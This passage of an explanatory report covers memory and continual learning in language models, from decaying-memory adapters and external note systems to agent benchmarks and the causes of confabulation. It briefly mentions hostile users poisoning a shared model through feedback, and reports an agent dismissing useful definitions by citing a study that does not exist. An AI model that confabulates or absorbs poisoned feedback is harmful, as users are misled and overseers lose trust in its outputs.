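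The researchers tested the system on 15 simulated users with about 600 events each. In the full dataset, each simulated life spans 700 to 1,500 days. Most experiments used fixed sentences with codes in place of real words, such as "My favorite fruit is FRUIT_4", so the model could not guess from general knowledge. The correct answer was the current value while a fact was valid and "Unknown" after it had expired. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of fact, combining questions asked before and after expiry.

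| System | Average | Lasting | Repeated | Revised | Brief | One-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard continual-learning method | 42 | 60 | 66 | 41 | 13 | 31 |
| Decaying memory | 56 | 40 | 76 | 56 | 44 | 65 |
| Decaying memory with ideal choice of columns | 60 | 39 | 75 | 57 | 59 | 68 |
| Ideal columns and a controller told how long facts last | 65 | 56 | 72 | 51 | 77 | 68 |

The standard method recalled 82% of valid facts but never answered "Unknown" after a fact expired. It was designed to prevent forgetting and could not distinguish an old fact from a current one. The decaying memory performed better overall than the standard method, and slightly better than a trained system of the same size that stored facts as text (55%).

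The decaying memory did badly, however, on the facts a user would most want it to keep. It recalled lasting facts, such as a profession, only 34% of the time while they were still true. Most failures came after long delays and many other writes, because facts share columns and each write resets the lifespan of the columns it uses. A profession stored for years can end up with the short lifespan of a later remark about lunch. Adding a separate set of 32 columns for lasting facts raised recall to 75% but doubled the adapter to 22 megabytes per user. It also reduced how often the system correctly answered "Unknown" for lasting facts that had expired, from 78% to 27%.

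Weights do not decay with time, so the researchers simulated fading by applying a formula for each simulated gap. The results therefore do not show how quickly facts fade from a model's weights on their own. The experiment does show that storing facts and forgetting them are separate problems, and that interference from other writes remains even when the designers choose where each fact goes. When the users' facts and questions were in natural language, the average was 54%, close to the 56% with fixed sentences.

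Deliberate fading could matter for other methods too. Search Engine Journal notes that once a model has moved a false statement into its long-term weights, correcting the source no longer helps, and that the problem of removing one fact without harming others is still unsolved. As described so far, neither self-distillation nor the sleep framework includes a way to make a particular fact expire.

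### How the tests compare

The main scores are hard to compare because each group measured something different. A lasting memory has to survive many separate updates, and the model has to be able to use what it stored.

| Method | Largest model tested | Updates in a row | Tests of using what was learned | Tests after later learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 14 billion parameters (7 billion for facts) | Three skills; facts in one batch | Indirect questions | For skills |
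| Generated replay | 4 billion | Usually one | New tasks, not new facts | For old abilities |
| Sleep framework | 8 billion | Two languages; facts in one batch | Translation; questions without the passage | For the first language |
| MemSFT | 235 billion | One field | Tasks in that field | None |
| Deep Fusion Memory | 8 billion | One pass through a collection of texts | Questions that combine facts | None |
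| Decaying memory | 1.7 billion | About 600 events per user | Mostly filling in a missing value | Up to 1,500 simulated days |

Self-distillation has the strongest result on using new facts, but the model was not trained further after it learned the disaster facts. The decaying memory has by far the longest series of updates, but the tests on its 600 events mostly measured whether a 1.7-billion-parameter model could fill in a blank. MemSFT works with the largest model, though the size is less impressive than it looks because that model's weights never change. SEAL belongs with the batch methods here because Behrouz and colleagues gave it all 200 passages in one run.

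No one has yet shown that any of these methods lets a model learn facts one at a time from ordinary conversation, still use them after weeks of other learning, and keep its older knowledge intact. Google's October announcement does not change this, and neither does the "dreaming" that Anthropic presented in November 2026. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes dreaming as a process in which Claude models correct their written notes between sessions.

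The gap may exist partly because of what researchers have chosen to measure. They could extend Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment slightly by teaching the model the disaster articles, then twenty more batches on other subjects, and then asking the indirect questions again. A score near 98% would be strong evidence of lasting storage. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest the score would be much lower, but they used stranger facts and much shorter training runs, so the outcome is hard to predict.

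## Why released models stay fixed, and the outside memories used instead

Even if researchers found a training method that never damaged what a model already knew, companies would have other reasons not to change a released model after every conversation. Most of these reasons exist because many people share the same model.

Sharing one set of weights among all users keeps costs down, because a server can load it once and answer many users at the same time. The company can also spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. For one user's conversations to change only that user's answers, the company would need separate weights for that user. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million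 users would need 16 million gigabytes. A LoRA adapter for each user would be far smaller. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the size of one adapter to a short iPhone video, and the larger of Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's adapters took 22 megabytes. The computing is harder to reduce than the storage, because every conversation would need its own training run, and O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that the run would need a couple of dozen rewordings of each fact.

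Training one shared model on everyone's conversations would avoid the personal copies, but private information could then reach other users. Models can reproduce text they trained on, so a detail from one company's files might appear in an answer to a competitor. That detail would also be hard to remove from the model. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory methods, rates memory inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, and memory outside it as the strongest. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' traffic to detect attacks. It promised not to train new models on this data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A company that had already trained a model on the data could hardly keep the promise to delete it.

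A shared model could also learn from people who want to corrupt it. Transformer notes that if user feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily make a chatbot racist. A user who is confident but wrong could do similar harm on a smaller scale. Transformer also warns that even well-meaning users would eventually make the model forget its original training, which is the forgetting problem again.

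The last reason is that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior and expected a similar result for Fable 5, because the two products use the same underlying model with different safeguards. It could not assume this about a model that had since learned from a million conversations. Gabe Goodhart told IBM that developers rely on static weights to build trust, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, adds that many methods for aligning models assume a single, unchanging base model.

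No arrangement deals with all of these problems. Personal adapters would keep one user's secrets and mistakes away from everyone else, but the company would have to test millions of slightly different models. A single shared model would be easier to test but harder to protect. Some companies may still accept these drawbacks for particular customers. Engram, a startup whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, advertises models that are "always training" to keep up with a customer's changing work.

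### How an outside memory works

Most products leave the weights unchanged and save information outside the model. Meta researchers introduced an early form of this, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. In RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the context window before the model answers. Web search in ChatGPT or Gemini works this way. Han and colleagues distinguish RAG from memory because RAG needs only a collection and a way to search it, while a memory system also needs a way to choose what to save, when to revise it and what to delete.

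Systems differ in the details, but a typical one works in six steps.

1. **Selection.** During or after a conversation, a program picks out what seems worth keeping. Often this program is the language model itself, working from special instructions.
2. **Writing.** The program saves the original words or turns them into a short note, ideally with the date and source.
3. **Upkeep.** It merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes notes that are out of date.
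4. **Retrieval.** When the user asks something later, the program looks for relevant notes. Many systems give every note a vector, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and take the notes closest to the question. Others follow links between notes, or skip the search and use one short file.
5. **Insertion.** The program copies the chosen notes into the context window beside the question.
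6. **Use.** The model reads the notes as it would any other text and answers.

None of these steps changes the weights. Transformer describes Claude's memory of past chats as a separate database that the model can consult much as it reads an attached file. Anthropic offers businesses a similar feature for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, customers use it to save corrections people make mid-conversation, instead of having staff edit the agent's instructions by hand. The retailer Rakuten says memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, and the document company Wisedocs says it made checking documents 30% faster. These are customers' own figures on a product page, so they are weak evidence of how much the memory itself contributed.

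How much notes help depends on the model that writes and reads them. Anthropic had two models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files that lasted between games. The files improved Fable 5's results three times more than the older Opus 4.8's. *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten models in three agent programs with various memories, also found that models differed widely in how they used the same memory.

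Outside notes have advantages over training because a fact needs only one mention, a user can delete a wrong note, and a company can keep the notes when it replaces the model. This may be why a searchable store beat every weight-changing method in Thede and colleagues' test of Wikidata updates.

### A changed employer, step by step

A nurse tells an AI assistant in January that she works at Northfield Hospital. In June she asks for podcast recommendations and mentions that she has just changed jobs to Lakeside Clinic, a longer drive. In October, in a new session, she asks for a letter to her employer requesting parental leave. The assistant should address the letter to Lakeside, but each step can go wrong.

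| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The program picks out the new job from a message about podcasts | It saves only her taste in podcasts |
| Writing | It writes "Has worked at Lakeside Clinic since June 2026" | The note is vague, undated or false |
| Upkeep | It marks the Northfield note as out of date | Both notes remain and contradict each other |
| Retrieval | The request for a leave letter brings up her employer | The search returns notes about her family |
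| Insertion | The Lakeside note enters the context window | Other notes take up the available space |
| Use | The model addresses the letter to Lakeside | The model reads both notes and picks Northfield |

If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the letter would be right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Real failures are probably not independent, but a system can be fairly reliable at every step and still disappoint users.

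Finding the right note is difficult because a user's request about parental leave is closer in meaning to a note about her children than to one about her job. A designer can avoid the search by putting a short profile of the user into every session, but the model may then bring up irrelevant facts. Pathways AI's August 2026 essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory for often doing this, and gives the joking example of an answer about fruit flies that ends by relating them to the user's job search.

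Dates help with contradictions. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, store each event as a point in a graph and link it to events that came before, after or at about the same time. To answer a question, the program finds the events that match it best and follows links from them at random, favoring events close together in time. It ranks every event it reaches by

score = α × number of links + β × closeness to other events + γ × number of visits

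where α, β and γ set the importance of each part. The best-ranked events go into the prompt with their dates, so the model can see that Lakeside came after Northfield. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this made answers about the order of events about 5% more accurate than ordinary RAG did. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan also report about 7% less forgetting than with fine-tuning. That is surprisingly little for a model whose weights never change, and it presumably means that the system often failed to find what it had stored.

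The same design could still rank the nurse's old job at Northfield above her new one, because a job she mentioned once may have few links, while events from her years at Northfield have many. To keep the graph small, the program also deletes old events and events with few links. It might delete the new job because nothing connects to it, or years later because the entry is old, even if she still works there.

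### Whether agents improve with experience

A test with the nurse's letter would measure recall. An assistant that works in one place for months should also get better at its job, and in 2026 several groups built benchmarks to measure this improvement. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 301 problems in six related series, such as fixing bugs in one codebase, playing poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness, and forecasting furniture sales. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems.

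In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

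Strong models can do well on such problems without learning anything from them. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a full reset before every problem, and calculate

gain = (reward with memory − reward with resets) ÷ (maximum reward − reward with resets)

If a system averages 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with memory, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 25% of the possible improvement.

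The table shows eight of the 12 systems. "Full transcript" means that everything so far stays in the context window. A notepad is a set of notes that the model edits itself. Mem0 extracts notes automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, condense long conversations automatically. The figures on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard differ slightly from those in the paper, except for one that differs greatly.

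| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard, November 2026 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
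| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the transcript works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support only the weaker claim that memory systems added little, and sometimes did harm, when the series of problems was short enough for the transcript to fit in the context window. Claude Code tied with the full transcript on the leaderboard, Mem0 did at least as well as the transcript with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error (up to 9 points) cover most of these differences. The series have between 12 and 120 problems, and Parth Asawa asks, in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), whether the transcript would still do as well after hundreds or thousands.

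He also describes how agents fail. One agent overestimated bed frame sales in New York, then underestimated them, and then returned to its first forecast instead of trying a number in between. Another, in a series on patient survival, dismissed useful definitions as belonging to a different study, which did not exist. He tentatively suggests that memory systems have weak results because an agent with written notes may trust them too much to revise them when the facts change.

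The paper also splits the gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when only older experience can help. Plasticity is the gain while conditions stay the same. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. The full transcript with GPT-5.4 and the ACE playbook had almost no stability, so most of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

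How researchers arrange the tasks affects what such a test can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks, in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, with ordinary series without that guarantee. The controlled series showed more clearly which memories helped an agent learn new things. On ordinary series and on tasks set aside for testing, memory often brought only limited gains and could make the agent worse. A company whose tasks vary widely should therefore expect less from an agent's memory than benchmarks designed to allow reuse suggest.

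The most recent results suggest that experience mostly saves time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested five agents on series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. It measured efficiency as the average of the best score so far over the 30 minutes. An agent that jumped from 0 to 80 points after 5 minutes would average 67, while one that took 15 minutes would average 40, though both would finish with 80.

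Keeping everything from earlier problems raised this average for all five agents. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gained about 21 points, while Claude Opus 5 and two GPT models gained between 3 and 8. But the final answers were hardly better. Agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 at the end, when only two of the five were still ahead. Most comparisons use a single pair of runs, and some of the time saved may come from reusing code. When Qin and colleagues gave agents only written insights from earlier tasks, the agents started and searched differently, but their final results did not consistently improve.

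Two other benchmarks also show uneven progress. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents build up a library of skills over five series of 100 tasks. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and subject. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional assignments with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the assignments. This score is harder to interpret as a measure of learning because it does not subtract what the same agent could do without experience. An agent may fail the third level because it forgot the second or because the third is too hard for it.

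These results don't cover the newest models. The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, and none used a model released after April.

### Context as a substitute for learning

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* uses a broader definition, in which an update can change the weights, the stored notes or both:

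(new weights, new notes) = update(old weights, old notes, experience)

In the products described here, only the notes change, and the weights stay the same. By this definition, but not by Transformer's, the nurse's assistant learned that she had moved. It would also get no credit in Hendrycks and colleagues' storage test, which bars external tools. Changing the definition would not make the letter more accurate, so the disagreement about what such systems can do is more important.

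Hendrycks and colleagues call using a long context in place of memory a "capability contortion." Khoja and Hiscott argue that this is impractical over weeks or months, and that a model needs a dedicated memory, perhaps in the form of lasting changes to its weights.

Others think that a large enough context would make such changes unnecessary. Patel describes this argument in his June 2026 essay but rejects it. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful, so if a model could hold six months of work in its context window and learn from it there, nobody would need to move the lessons into the weights. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly told readers that if companies keep scaling up their systems, the result will be indistinguishable from human learning.

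Someone who read 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 12 million words, or 16 million tokens, in six months of working days. Transformer puts the largest context windows at 1–2 million tokens, and Google's sleep framework handled 10 million in a test it was specially trained for. By this measure, six months of text is nearly within reach. But a job also involves meetings, screens and places, and video fills a context window much faster than text. Even if the material fits, the model may not use it well, as the weak gains on short series show.

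Patel makes several arguments against relying on context. Current training works best where a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in a simulator, which is possible for code but not for building a business or winning an election. Those tasks require learning from a few slow, messy experiences, and nobody knows whether practice on simulated tasks will teach a model to do that. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on long contexts when they were trained on shorter ones. By Patel's estimate, 30–50% of an AI company's computing goes to answering users, which he considers wasteful because the most informative problems arise there and the model retains nothing from them. He argues that a context that grows with every user is impractical, and that people seem to generalize partly because they compress what they experience.

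Saved notes partly address the complaint about waste. In an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel responds by comparing them to people learning the saxophone by passing written notes from one session to the next. The comparison is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words, but less so for facts, since a single line of text can record where a nurse works.

Patel's argument also raises a difficulty for changing the weights. He accepts that models need about a million times as much data as people do during training, but learn quickly from a few examples within a session. Training on rare experiences would therefore use the slower way of learning, so his case depends on someone finding a much more efficient way to train. Asawa similarly expects changes to the weights to do better in the long run, though he thinks notes and context will keep improving for a year or two.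 He adds that developers may have to start training from scratch with learning itself as the goal.

Amodei has been less worried. In August 2025 he said that models already learn within the context, and that developers could train them to do this better or even update their weights during a session. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as Stellar Moments summarizes it, he suggested that learning on the job might not be a separate problem. One example from Anthropic gives this some support. The company says that Fable 5 took a day to update code throughout a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The model did this with fixed weights. But such a project can be finished in one long effort, so it does not show how well the model would do a job that continues from day to day.

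### The forecasts in December 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Others gave longer or vaguer timelines.

| Forecast | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: a major obstacle that will not be solved within the next few years | June 2025 | Right so far, but most of the period is still to come |
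| Amodei: some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems | August 2025 | Too vague to settle |
| Khoja: 50% chance of a public model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030 | October 2025 | Not yet due |
| Douglas: solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | By February 2026 | Not met, with under four weeks left |

Douglas did not define "satisfying," so whether his claim holds depends on what he meant. If he meant lasting changes to the weights of a released model, nothing public comes close. Google's sleep framework is still research, and Anthropic's "dreaming" edits notes rather than weights. If good notes are enough, he has a better case, since agents with memory now work noticeably faster. But memory delivers only about a quarter of the possible improvement and hardly changes the final answers, so it is difficult to call it a solution. Anthropic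 may have something better that it has not released.

Storage is worth ten of the hundred points, so even a model that was perfect at everything else would need more than half of the storage points to score above 95. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least an even chance that, by the end of 2028, a company will have released a model that passes most of the storage tests without outside notes.

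## Why a model gives an answer it does not have

External notes can supply a fact that is missing from a model's weights. If the notes don't contain it either, the model should respond that it doesn't have the answer, but often it does not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

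Confabulated answers originate in the first stage of training. Models also have internal machinery that can stop these answers, but it works imperfectly, and the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to improve it.

### How true text produces false statements

Pretraining, the initial training to predict the next word, produces a base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns this model into an assistant.

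Some false statements repeat errors in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it trained on were true. Their argument compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. A model that makes many mistakes when used this way must therefore also make mistakes when it writes statements.

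The judge's test is half true statements, drawn in the same proportions as the training text, and half false ones, drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of those falsehoods. For any base model,

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives all statements above the threshold with the share of real text they make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and further training would make that change.

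Suppose a base model writes only statements about the birthdays of 100 people, who come up equally often. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The training text covers 80 of the people, and birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the other 20. A calibrated model gives 80% of its probability to the birthdays it has learned and spreads the other 20% evenly over every date for the remaining people. Each of those statements ends up just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. These 20 make up a tenth of the judge's test, and the formula gives

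2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%

This model writes a false birthday 19.9% of the time, so the bound is close to the true rate. The bound applies to any method that fits a model closely to its training text, whether or not the model is a transformer or predicts one word at a time.

The argument extends a result about calibration that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem applied to "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. The 2025 version also covers questions from a user and the option of answering "I don't know."

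### Facts that appear only once

In the birthday example, the share of missing people was given. Nobody knows this share for real training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate it. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, the next item is likely to be new. Kalai and colleagues call the share of such items the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

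The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how many other birthdays the text left out. This holds even if the model has memorized every one of them, so the claim is not that models forget what they saw only once.

The same researchers published a revised version of the work in *Nature*. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge, the theorem behind the 20% figure describes a stylized setting. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the other answers, and there is only one way to write it. The training text contains no errors, and users ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. With N mentions in the training text, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

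share of false answers ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

The third term is large unless N is very large. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is as follows.

| Birthday mentions in the training text | Guaranteed share of false answers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

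The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for a large collection of facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for such collections, an efficient training method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to the minimum.

The condition about how often users ask matters in practice. Suppose a text mentions 80 famous people ten times each and 20 obscure people once each. The obscure people are a fifth of the total but account for only 20 of the 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. A user who mostly asks about people the text never mentions would get far more false answers than that figure suggests.

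The theory fits some familiar patterns. Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2026 experimental study by Miao and Kearns, which largely confirmed the predicted relationship between false answers, the singleton rate and calibration.

### False answers with other causes

The singleton rate sets only a minimum for the error rate, which can be much higher. For example, invented references to books and articles have been one of the best-known kinds of confabulation, yet the singleton rate for references should be low. Authors want people to notice their work, so a typical article appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other articles' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

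The singleton rate also cannot explain some of the errors in Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia results, because the models had encoded many of the facts they failed to recall. The statistical argument is strongest for facts that are absent from the weights, and explaining errors about encoded facts requires an account of how models recall them.

A model can also be badly suited to a question that requires no stored fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. Models read tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

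### A default of declining

Post-training should stop a model from guessing a person's birthday when it hasn't stored the date. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described part of the mechanism that prevents such guesses in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They divided the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognizable, such as a sport or a first name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

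One of the researchers' examples used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they gave the model, outside a chat, the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it generated an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a person. Three groups of features caused the difference.

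1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model's default is to decline.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features. These suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "basketball."

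To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known entity" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a sport, apparently at random, and sometimes answered chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply.

The mechanism responds to a familiar name even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name activated some of the "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. Once the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to name a paper.

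This plausibly explains one common kind of confabulation, in which a model invents details about someone it has plenty of other information about. But the evidence comes from a few prompts in one model. The interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

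Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found something similar in Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for known and unknown entities. Adding one or the other to the vectors could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the directions with a tool trained on the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a fact from the subject's name to the end of the question, which is the last step in the recall route that Geva and colleagues traced.

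A later forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended this beyond English and found entity features that several languages share, mostly in layers 4 to 10. When asked in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet the features still controlled its behavior on that question. This is further evidence that they track familiarity rather than whether the stored fact is right.

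### Recognition that barely affects the answer

A model can also answer a question about an unfamiliar name even when its internal vectors distinguish that name from familiar ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 invented entities, such as the country of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From the fifth layer onward, a simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly using the model's internal vectors. In a larger test, the model still answered about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

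The researchers compared the direction that best distinguishes invented entities from real ones with the direction that makes the model refuse. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In four models from three developers, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The cosine was almost the same in Gemma 2 2B before and after post-training, so the weak connection probably dates from pretraining.

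When the researchers added a detection direction calculated from the model's own activity to its vectors, the model invented more answers. A second detection direction, based on the words that typically open cautious and confident replies, reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction gave the best results.

| Type of question | Result with the combined direction |
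|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora" (30) | 60% refused, compared with 13% before |
| Real entities (55) | 1.8% wrongly refused |

The 1.8% represents one wrongly refused question, so the true rate of wrong refusals is uncertain. Galeone and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the angle, because it did not predict which behaviors they could control. Their classifier may have partly relied on how invented names sound, though it could also separate well-known real entities from obscure ones.

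Galeone and colleagues amplified one of a model's entity features up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals. This seems to conflict with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who could control refusals in the same family of model through its entity features. The difference may be due to the layer. Galeone and colleagues used a feature in layer 22 of 26, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found entity recognition strongest around layer 9. The model may already have retrieved or made up an answer by layer 22, so that amplifying the feature there was too late to affect it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

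Models differ in how often they make up an answer when they could decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented names of bacteria and allowed them to answer "NA". The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

### How well models estimate their own accuracy

Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. A better guide would be the probability that the specific answer is right, and models have some information about this. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), cited by Galeone and colleagues, found that a language model's estimates of what it knows broadly match what it gets right.

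Post-training can damage these estimates. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less well.

Good calibration would not be enough to prevent confabulation. Kalai and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gets every question wrong and gives every answer a confidence of 0%. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who ignores the confidence figures gets only false statements. To avoid confabulating, a model also has to withhold answers when its confidence is low.

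### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

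Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. A model could therefore score lower by admitting uncertainty than by making something up, even on this benchmark.

The remedy they propose is to state the cost of an error in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p,

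expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and the model does better to decline. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2 points, but its own formula and the *Nature* version give 3.)

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (usual grading) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
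|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The SAT and other exams have penalized wrong answers, and some AI benchmarks do too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and a model that declined every question would have placed fourth among the 36 tested. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt penalties as well, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if the well-known leaderboards still reward guessing. They also want benchmarks to include the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline to guess elsewhere.

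### What restraint costs in correct answers

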